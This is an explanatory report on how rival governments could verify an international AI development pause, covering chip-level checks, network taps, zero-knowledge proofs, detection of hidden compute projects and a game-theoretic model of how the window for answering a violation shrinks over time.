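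Inspectors may be able to rule out training without looking at any data. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each computes for the model's parameters, whereas a group of chips doing inference mostly receives prompts and sends back answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow connections to everything else. They think this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology.

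A full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack of chips would need about 28 hours to send it once, while ordinary training sends a new set every few seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference.

Developers have found ways to train with much less communication, by compressing the gradients and exchanging them rarely. A participant in the Plan A discussion used figures from a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way to estimate that the 10-megabyte limit would slow the training of a trillion-parameter model only about tenfold. The estimate is rough, since the smaller model used 20 groups of chips and a frontier run would need thousands. A tight limit would also get in the way of legitimate services that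 send or receive a lot of data, such as video generation.

### Chips, sensors and people

Some checks use features built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two that already exist. A chip can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia product with current security updates, and a feature called confidential computing can prove which code is running in a protected part of the chip. These proofs rely on secret keys, and a government that obtained the keys could forge the proofs. Chinese officials might suspect Nvidia of handing the keys to an American operator.

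Baker and colleagues combine these features with the other methods in a system of six layers.

| Layer | How it could test the claim about inference | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip security features** | Chips produce signed evidence of the code they ran | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Inspectors compare recorded traffic with the reported work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
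| **Power meters and other sensors** | Inspectors check whether the reported work explains the chips' activity | Estimates are imprecise, and re-running work takes separate trusted computers |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | An employee reports a secret training run | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors look for contradictions between engineers' accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
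| **National intelligence** | Spies and intercepted messages reveal a violation | Other countries cannot easily confirm the evidence |

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Several imperfect layers can also provide a strong check together. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, at least one would expose it 87.5% of the time. But some failures would not be independent. A room of undeclared chips inside a declared building could escape the taps, the sensors and the chip features, and inspectors would have to find it by searching the building or hear about it from someone who worked there.

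### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures adds 0.4 to 100 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, then adds 100, it gets 101. AI chips perform many additions in parallel, so their order can vary, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which word a model produces next. An honest operator might therefore fail a check, and a dishonest one could blame a mismatch on rounding or hide messages in word choices that inspectors cannot verify.

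Cankaya proposes recording whatever affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chips processed together. The isolated computers can then repeat the additions in the same order, even on different hardware. A reader commenting on the online version of the draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would prevent an exact match. Researchers have shown that one model's inference can be repeated exactly, but the reader argued that requiring this of an entire fleet would mean either freezing all the software or retesting it after every update.

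Experience so far suggests that repeatable arithmetic is practical, at least for a developer that controls its own software. A participant in the Plan A discussion pointed out that the developers DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use it in large training runs, and that Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5%. Inspectors could also accept answers that are statistically close enough, although this would make cheating slightly easier.

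Technical faults will still cause some false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 re-runs of honestly declared work fails by accident. If inspectors make 3,000 checks a month at each of 100 data centres, they will get about 30 false alarms a month in total. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every alarm as a violation, but a cheat can escape detection if they dismiss them all.

### Who can trust the computers that do the checking?

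The isolated computers handle the operator's secrets and decide whether it has complied, so both sides have reason to worry about who built them. Inspecting the chips would not rule out tampering. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing how its materials were treated during manufacture. They added no circuits, so even an electron microscope could barely detect the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

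Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each set runs the same check, and a result leaves the room only if every set produces it. Simple optical devices, which both sides can examine under a microscope, control where the data goes. Fast AI chips that nobody trusts can do the heavy calculation, provided they receive only the inputs. Because these chips never receive the answer the operator recorded, they cannot fake a match.

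*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a separate data centre that both sides have examined and accept, along with simple checking hardware in ordinary data centres. One shared facility would be easier to guard than a checking room in every data centre, but operators would have to send their secrets to it. Cankaya prefers a room on each site so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form, and acknowledges that this creates more places where information could leak.

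Stopping every leak is probably impossible. Cankaya thinks engineers could hold hidden signals from a data centre below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, but only 80 seconds to copy a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method. The inspectors' own computers handle such secrets in the checking room, so that room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the building. Even then, each deliberate computer failure could leak one bit, so the parties would need to limit how many failures they allow. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control.

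A zero-knowledge proof might make the room unnecessary. It proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's parameters or the prompt. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, but inspectors would need proofs only for the samples. Cankaya starts from a published test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If no proof failed that day, inspectors could be 95% confident that the operator had misreported less than 0.028% of its requests. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips, if the computing required keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the test.

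In the Plan A discussion, one participant found that proofs for small models took over a million times as much computation as the original calculation, but still thought them practical because inspectors could ask for proofs of only one token in a billion. One of the plan's contributors agreed about sampling but warned that bugs in earlier proof systems had let people prove false statements. Existing systems also tend to reveal the model's general design. The million-fold figure includes the work of reproducing the chip's exact rounding. Leaving that out made the proofs about ten times faster but would let a cheat hide some information in the model's choice of words.

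The equipment itself should cost little compared with the chips. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost under 0.01% of the site's cost. Tapping the much faster connections inside the data centre is harder and would probably mean recording only random portions of the traffic.

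### What would work today?

Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and interview staff immediately, if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods they examined needed years of development. Both can be true because access can replace missing technology. If nobody has built chips that can securely report their location, an inspector can go and check where the existing chips are. This requires the host government to give up more secrecy, so its feasibility depends on how much both governments want the agreement.

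Baker and colleagues were also cautiously optimistic in July 2025. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but expected that a state could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers had made substantial progress. They thought whistleblowers and interviews could provide some assurance in the meantime.

Harack and colleagues, writing the same month, give the most definite timetable. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable if governments introduced them immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training across many small sites and even secret military uses of AI may need checking. A treaty that exempted military systems, or required most of the chips to be switched off, might be verifiable sooner.

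These assessments are not fully independent, because Scher and Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors, both helped to write the Oxford report. But the authors agree that the main obstacle is unfinished engineering, which money and time could overcome.

By late 2026, work on verification had reached the stage of small pilots. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has also tested memory wiping. By one reading of its results, wiping a rack took about a day and still left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, although a design without disks in the racks might need less than an hour.

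Lucid Computing is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, in a government-funded research institute in Europe. The 18-month project covers where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they are running. The institute's experts will try to defeat the system, using a plan that Lucid will not see beforehand, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid says this is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and it covers 16 chips, compared with 100,000 in the example data centre.

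Lucid also reports Amodo's grades for the whole field. Work on the basic algorithms has advanced well, but the security of the re-running computers, the safe installation of taps and the physical audits are all "not on track". Attempts to defeat a re-running system had not begun. Both firms build this equipment and would benefit from more funding, so they have some reason to stress how much work remains. Still, slow progress on a tamper-proof guard processor for existing AI chips supports their account. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one in under two years, but in the summer of 2026 a participant in the Plan A discussion could find little progress on it.

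Five years of serious work, started when the Oxford report came out, would have ended in mid-2030, a year after the AI Futures Project's imagined deal. Plan A's opening ban on training is easier to check, because inspectors could combine slow cables with frequent visits and would only need to recognise approved models doing inference. The later stage, in which companies train new models up to an agreed ceiling, would be much harder to check. Training connects thousands of chips at high speed, so inspectors would have to put a whole cluster behind one set of taps or monitor the fast connections inside it. They would also have to judge whether a new training method was allowed, with no approved model to compare it with.

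## Could a country hide a project?

A government could pass every check at its declared data centres while training a forbidden model somewhere else. To catch it, a rival would have to find unreported chips, buildings or people. How hard this is depends mostly on the size of the project.

The table below shows how much power hidden clusters of different sizes would draw if each H100 drew about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. It also shows how long they would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the training cap in MIRI's draft agreement, at the speed MIRI assumes for each H100. Newer chips do more work for the same power. The last column is a rough judgement.

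| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Likeliest source of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8** | 11 kilowatts | Nearly 4 years | An informant |
| **100** | 140 kilowatts | Under 4 months | An informant or sales records |
| **10,000** | 14 megawatts | About 27 hours | Sales records, electricity records or an informant |
| **1.5 million** | 2.1 gigawatts | About 11 minutes | Satellite images and electricity records |

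### Looking for chips, buildings and people

Records of chip production and sales can in principle reveal a project of any size. If auditors know how many chips factories have made, they can subtract those in declared data centres and those scrapped to find how many are unaccounted for. *Introducing Plan A* expects new production to be easy to control, with auditors from both countries in the few factories that make AI chips. Chips sold before the agreement are harder to find, since auditors have to trace them through old customer records.

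Small errors in these records matter a lot. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents (chips of all kinds, counted by how many H100s would match their computing power) at the start of 2029. Records that were 99.5% complete would omit a million of them.

Some of this record-keeping already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that in January 2026 the US government began requiring chipmakers to verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. To track chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, the United States would need access to records in China.

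A location check estimates where a chip is. A computer at a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. This is good evidence that the chip is still in the right region, but it doesn't identify the building. A chip that fails to answer may be hidden, broken or switched off, and older chips may lack the feature. Location checks are therefore most useful alongside a register, because auditors can use them to decide which chips to ask about.

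Very large data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and the biggest sites use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which a thermal camera might detect. But neither image shows what a building is for. A 14-megawatt AI cluster draws about as much power as an ordinary data centre or a factory, so analysts would probably need another clue before they took an interest in it. Electricity records could provide one by showing that a site used more power than its stated business required, but a government that controls the grid also controls the records. It is unclear how large a site would have to be for satellites to find it reliably.

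People can expose projects that are too small for satellites to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers that whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work are the most effective ways to find a covert project. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, and financial records may show that someone is renting chips or hiring specialists. Governments could also reward informants. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

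The chance that somebody reveals a secret project depends on how many people know about it. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a project of 200 people and 18% for one of 20. In practice a government would choose people who were loyal or afraid, so the true chances could be much lower. Even the Soviet biological weapons programme, with its huge staff, stayed officially secret for two decades.

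Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can at the sites they visit. Interviews help most when inspectors can compare the answers with other evidence. Lie detectors would add little at present, because scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening people. Scher thinks even an unreliable result might help inspectors decide where to look next.

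### How much could China hide under Plan A?

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, write that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

A reader commenting on a list of further research for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quoted a more detailed estimate. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China and the United States each carry out their side competently. The project estimates with 80% confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation". The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, or about 0.75% of the scenario's 200 million. The 98.5% figure is therefore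 close to the pessimistic end of the range.

At MIRI's assumed speed, 1.5 million H100s could perform 5×10^26 FLOP in under four days, so a hidden project of this size could break any of the proposed training caps. The AI Futures Project argues that it would still be too slow to win. It would have to both escape detection and make fast enough progress, which they give a less than 10% chance. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on behalf of the plan's authors gave about a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 while remaining undetected. They assumed that the project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal, and expected inspectors to notice if it used the legal expert-level AIs in declared data centres for its research.

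The estimate depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, a thirtyfold cut would make it about 14 times slower, with a range of roughly 6 to 22. Progress that would take the leading companies one year would then take the hidden project about 14 years, longer than Plan A lasts. But at the low end of the range it would take about six years, and the project could finish well before 2040 if nobody found it.

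The team behind the plan had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it and remains substantially uncertain. Most of their doubt about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. They also don't know whether companies can stop a government from stealing a finished model, or how much a hidden project could gain by training on a legal model's answers. A stolen expert-level model would make the shortage of compute matter much less, because the project would not have to train one itself.

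Plan A's openness also helps a hidden project, and *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* predicts that software progress will leak to covert projects, although hardware progress will not. The deal also has to start early enough, because a project that began with AI already able to do much of the research would have less left to achieve in secret. Better lie detectors, and AI auditors that protect a site's secrets, might make detection easier later, but the AI Futures Project lists both as still needing development.

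### Would the risk of failure deter a cheat?

The scenario concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting because it would probably fail. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might gain by signing the deal and running a secret project even if the project achieved nothing.

China would also get this benefit by complying, so it is a reason to sign the deal rather than to cheat on it. If China were caught cheating, the deal could end and the United States could speed up again. But a low chance of success is not enough to deter cheating. If a project succeeds one time in ten and rivals catch it the other nine, cheating is worthwhile when the gain from success is more than nine times the loss from getting caught. If some failures go unnoticed, a smaller gain is enough. A government that expects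 superintelligence to settle its rivalry for good might accept those odds, while one that expects AI to be an ordinary technology would not.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to the claim that the system would be "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side did its best to cheat. The parties would still have to trust each other's original declarations of compute, the inspectors and the rules of evidence. Another critic of the AI Futures Project argues that the plan has much detail on making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions. If auditors found that 0.3% of a country's chips were missing, somebody would have to decide whether this was an accounting error or a secret project, and that person's government might strongly prefer one answer.

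### Why research is harder to check than chips

An agreement that bans some AI research, as MIRI's draft does, needs inspectors to look for activity that may leave almost no physical trace. Scher cites Barnett's 2025 analysis of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that much computation in a day and a half. Few consumers own that many, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size.

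Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements have different effects at different scales. A secret laboratory would want a large cluster to test its ideas, but inspectors would be watching most of the large clusters. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs on these clusters for unfamiliar methods. A laboratory could still invent a method in secret, but it would risk exposure if it used the method on a monitored cluster. This check would not catch a laboratory with its own large hidden cluster. Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of compute slows research.

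Researchers with the right skills are also scarce. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many matter, though the count ranges from thousands (technical staff at the leading companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies). Governments could keep track of tens of thousands of people. They could station auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also require researchers to register their plans in advance, which would not stop a determined cheat but would make it harder to pass off forbidden work as an accident. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

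If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a shortage of experts will no longer hold back a secret project. The project will need only compute, because it can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. It will also have fewer employees who might talk. Small models may even run on consumer hardware. However, governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people, without the same legal and ethical objections. Software could read all the work of AI systems in declared data centres and flag forbidden research. But running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored nearly every cluster able to run one.

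Scher is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Checks on chips would also fail once small laboratories could train a dangerous AI, because anyone could then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, as *Introducing Plan A* accepts. Keeping the training method secret might not be enough. A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion pointed out that even if only the US and Chinese governments knew the method, each could still run superintelligent systems without the other knowing.

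### Training spread across many small sites

A country might try to split one training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Slow connections between the sites make this difficult. Astral Codex Ten reported in the summer of 2026 that the largest successful run of this kind had reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Even that run used specialised AI chips.

For a frontier run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 0.1% is 5×10^23 FLOP. That amount would not threaten an agreement that restricted only models near the frontier, but it is half of MIRI's cap and 50 times the level at which MIRI's draft requires inspectors to approve a run.

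Ordinary phones and computers are a more distant concern. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could use that many in secret. This could change if AI caused an economic boom and factories made far more consumer devices. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, the plan would limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Without a boom, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

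Spreading a project out makes its buildings harder to find but does much less to hide its chips. A hundred sites with 100 H100s each would still leave 10,000 chips unaccounted for in the sales records. Each site would also need staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

### What to do about an ambiguous alarm

Much of the evidence for a hidden project, such as a power line that seems too large for the factory it supplies, would be ambiguous. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a hidden project. The government's monitoring system raises an alarm 80% of the time if there is a project and 10% of the time if there is not. In 1,000 such cases, the system would raise an alarm in 40 of the 50 with a project and 95 of the 950 without one. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so the chance of a project after an alarm is about 30%. If there is no alarm, the chance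 falls to about 1%.

A 30% chance of cheating is a good reason to investigate, though not enough to prove a violation. The government could ask its rival for an explanation and run a second check that relies on different evidence. If the second check had the same error rates, another alarm would raise the chance of cheating to 77%, while a clear result would lower it to about 9%. Asking a second analyst to look at the same power line would add much less, because both analysts could make the same mistake.

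The government could also ask to inspect the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member country, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. For AI, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches. A refusal should increase suspicion, but honest governments may refuse too. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. If cheats would refuse nine times in ten and honest governments twice in ten, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of cheating from 30% to about 66%.

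Officials who trust the rival to different degrees will draw different conclusions from the same alarm. An official who put the chance of cheating at 1% before the alarm would now put it at 7%, while one who started at 20% would put it at 67%. They may also disagree about what a hidden project could do. At a 30% chance, a response is worthwhile if ignoring a real project would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. A request for an explanation does so little harm that it easily passes this test. A military strike does a great deal of harm, but a government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would destroy it might decide that even a strike passes. The parties could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance which alarms entitle them to an inspection. A worried government could then get one without first persuading its rival that the threat was serious.

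## How much time would each side have to answer a violation?

A rival that is cheating keeps advancing while a government investigates an ambiguous alarm. The government's response window is the time it has to detect a breakout and act while it can still recover what it has lost.

Negotiators designed the former nuclear deal with Iran to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. A forum essay, *AI breakout time*, suggests the same approach for AI. An agreement would limit chips and existing models so that a skilled team with ample resources would need two or three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Progress is hard to predict when AI helps with AI research, so the essay proposes aiming for up to three years to be confident of at least one. Stricter limits on either chips or models would lengthen this time, so negotiators could loosen one limit if they tightened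 the other.

The time available to answer a violation may be long enough when the parties sign but shrink later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this could happen during a pause. Its inputs are illustrative, so its dates show how the terms of an agreement depend on one another but do not predict how long a real agreement would last.

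### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The model starts with two countries near the automated coder milestone, with the follower six months behind the leader. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from that milestone to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's discoveries.

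Suppose the leader halts when the gap in capability is G₀. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. The gap G therefore shrinks at a rate of a + δG a month and reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind would catch up in six months if it could maintain its speed, but it slows down because it has less left to copy as the gap closes and must rely more on its own slower research. If u is 3.9, catching up takes 12 months.

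Gan takes these figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by about 4–8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both estimates are judgements. Gan infers from them that diffusion accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. In the full model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion.

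This gives the leader some room to stop alone. In Gan's scenario, a race at full speed carries an 80% probability of catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the probability falls to 29%, but by then the follower has caught up. A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead if it keeps at least about 0.85% of its compute on capability research. Some domestic rules increase the danger. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader most when its AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up and build equally dangerous systems, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 97%.

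When both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed and both have more time for safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 7% after a joint pause of 24 months and to 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other, for example by a defensive intervention. If the second country's programme also finishes, the 24-month figure is 79%, so most of the benefit depends on this assumption.

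### Why the window shrinks

During Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year has the same gap to close but twice the research capacity, and one that starts after two years has four times the capacity. Diffusion is no faster, but the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months if it starts cheating after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

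An inspector who compared the two countries' best models would see no change. A rule requiring inspectors to find any violation within ten months would protect the leader at the start, but after a year the follower could overtake the leader before inspectors found the violation. In Powell's account of preventive war, the balance of power itself shifts over time, but here the visible balance stays the same and each side becomes able to upset it more quickly.

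### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept an agreement and keep it. Survival is worth 1 to each, and control over the strategic outcome is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

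If both sides pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If one breaks out and the other never responds, the side that broke out gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

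This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both governments advance. With monitoring, a government that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. The threat to restart is credible because the government values racing at 1.0 and continuing to wait at 0.6.

Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a real violation, and w the response window in months. Monitoring exposes a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if not, while compliance brings 2.5. Compliance is at least as good if

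e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Monitoring also lowers each side's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Since cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither side will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches that limit when the window is 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, deterrence requires more monitoring than either side will accept.

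| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The follower's catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through a planned 36-month pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that date, but the governments would refuse to pay for them.

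At the start of the pause, monitoring at the minimum level would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout, and would expose one within the 12-month window only 32% of the time. This is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because a cheat's expected payoff is about 2.5 (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0), the same as for complying.

If a government broke out anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, each side would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if each spent that entire gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would still succeed about half the time. The agreement therefore protects a country much less if its rival's leader miscalculates or wants control more than Gan assumes.

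Racing also remains an equilibrium after both sides have signed, because each does better by advancing if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring has in effect turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

### What moves the date

The next table shows how changing one feature of the example at a time affects the last month at which both governments would accept and keep the agreement.

| Change to the example | Last month |
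|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never possible |
| **Restarting takes one month** | 14.8 |
| **Restarting takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Compute doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion** | 2.5 |
| **Follower has as much compute as the leader** | Never possible |
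| **Leader would win 55% of control in a race** | 10.8 |
| **Leader's own breakout also gets faster as chips accumulate** | 12.4 |
| **Both sides do the same verified safety research** | 25.5 |

The game ends at month 31.8, when the pause has only 4.2 months left and the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. For the same reason, a leader in this model can take a short pause, of less than 12 months, and keep its lead even if nobody monitors the follower. It could not safely repeat this, because after a year the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

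The cost of monitoring matters most among the things a negotiator could easily change, but nobody knows what it would be, and the figure of 27 has no empirical basis. Engineers expect verification equipment to cost little compared with the chips, but the model's cost is relative to the value governments place on survival and control, which nobody has measured.

The agreement is harder to sustain between near equals. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind can catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, because it does not depend on diffusion, which fades. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would fall to 3.45 months, and an agreement between the two countries would become possible.

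If the two countries are exactly level in both compute and capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. The time the other country has to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of progress, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

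A restraint agreement could narrow the gap between the rivals. In the Plan A scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, and China also gains access to American algorithms. These changes would shorten the time available to answer a violation even if total compute did not grow.

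Matched safety research lengthens the agreement by making cooperation more valuable. In the simulation, a 36-month pause is about a third less likely to end in catastrophe if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the 10% risk under cooperation to 6.8% and raises each side's payoff to about 2.6. Each side is then less tempted to break out and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would also have to verify the safety research, which could be difficult because much of it resembles capability research. Matched research still helps unless this verification adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

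### When governments disagree about the danger

The game's probabilities of catastrophe (10%, 20% and 40%) are lower than in Gan's simulation, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At 80%, the threat to restart is no longer credible. A government that restarted would have only a one-in-five chance of surviving to hold its half of control, which gives that half an expected value of 0.4. The extra cost of development alone is 0.6, so the government would rather keep waiting while its rival advances. The rival can work this out, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

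Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months of pause. At the baseline cost, cooperation is then possible until month 10.4. But the parties need some way to maintain the pause for the first six months without a credible threat.

If the risk is low, with a 28% chance that a full-speed race ends in catastrophe, the threat to restart the race is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less. Cooperation lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline cost and month 5.3 at half that cost. An agreement therefore seems to need governments that fear the race enough to pay for monitoring, but not so much that they wouldn't resume it after a violation.

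The two governments agree about the risk in all these cases. Suppose instead that the leader accepts the game's original probabilities while the follower thinks each is half as large, at 5%, 10% and 20%. By the same formulas, the follower values cooperation at 2.65, a successful breakout at 3.7 and a race at 1.6. It gains only 1.05 by cooperating instead of racing, and its temptation to break out, ln(2.1/1.05), is 0.69 instead of 0.38. At the baseline cost, an agreement that deters the follower and that it would also accept needs a window of almost 18 months. The actual window is 12 months at most, so no workable agreement exists.

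The governments might still sign an agreement. If the leader does not know what the follower believes, it may propose monitoring at a rate of 0.032 findings a month, which would deter a rival that shared its views. With the burden of monitoring included, the follower expects a payoff of about 1.79 from complying, 2.17 from cheating and 1.6 from refusing the deal, so it does best by signing and then cheating. The leader might suspect this and ask for more monitoring, but the amount required would impose a burden of about 1.56 on the follower, which would refuse. Fearon's argument about announcements implies that the follower could not settle the matter by declaring that it fears AI as much as the leader does.

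### Would the chips keep accumulating?

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it, as MIRI's draft would. According to Gan's equations, if both countries stopped adding chips on the day the pause began, the catch-up time would stay at about 15 months instead of shrinking.

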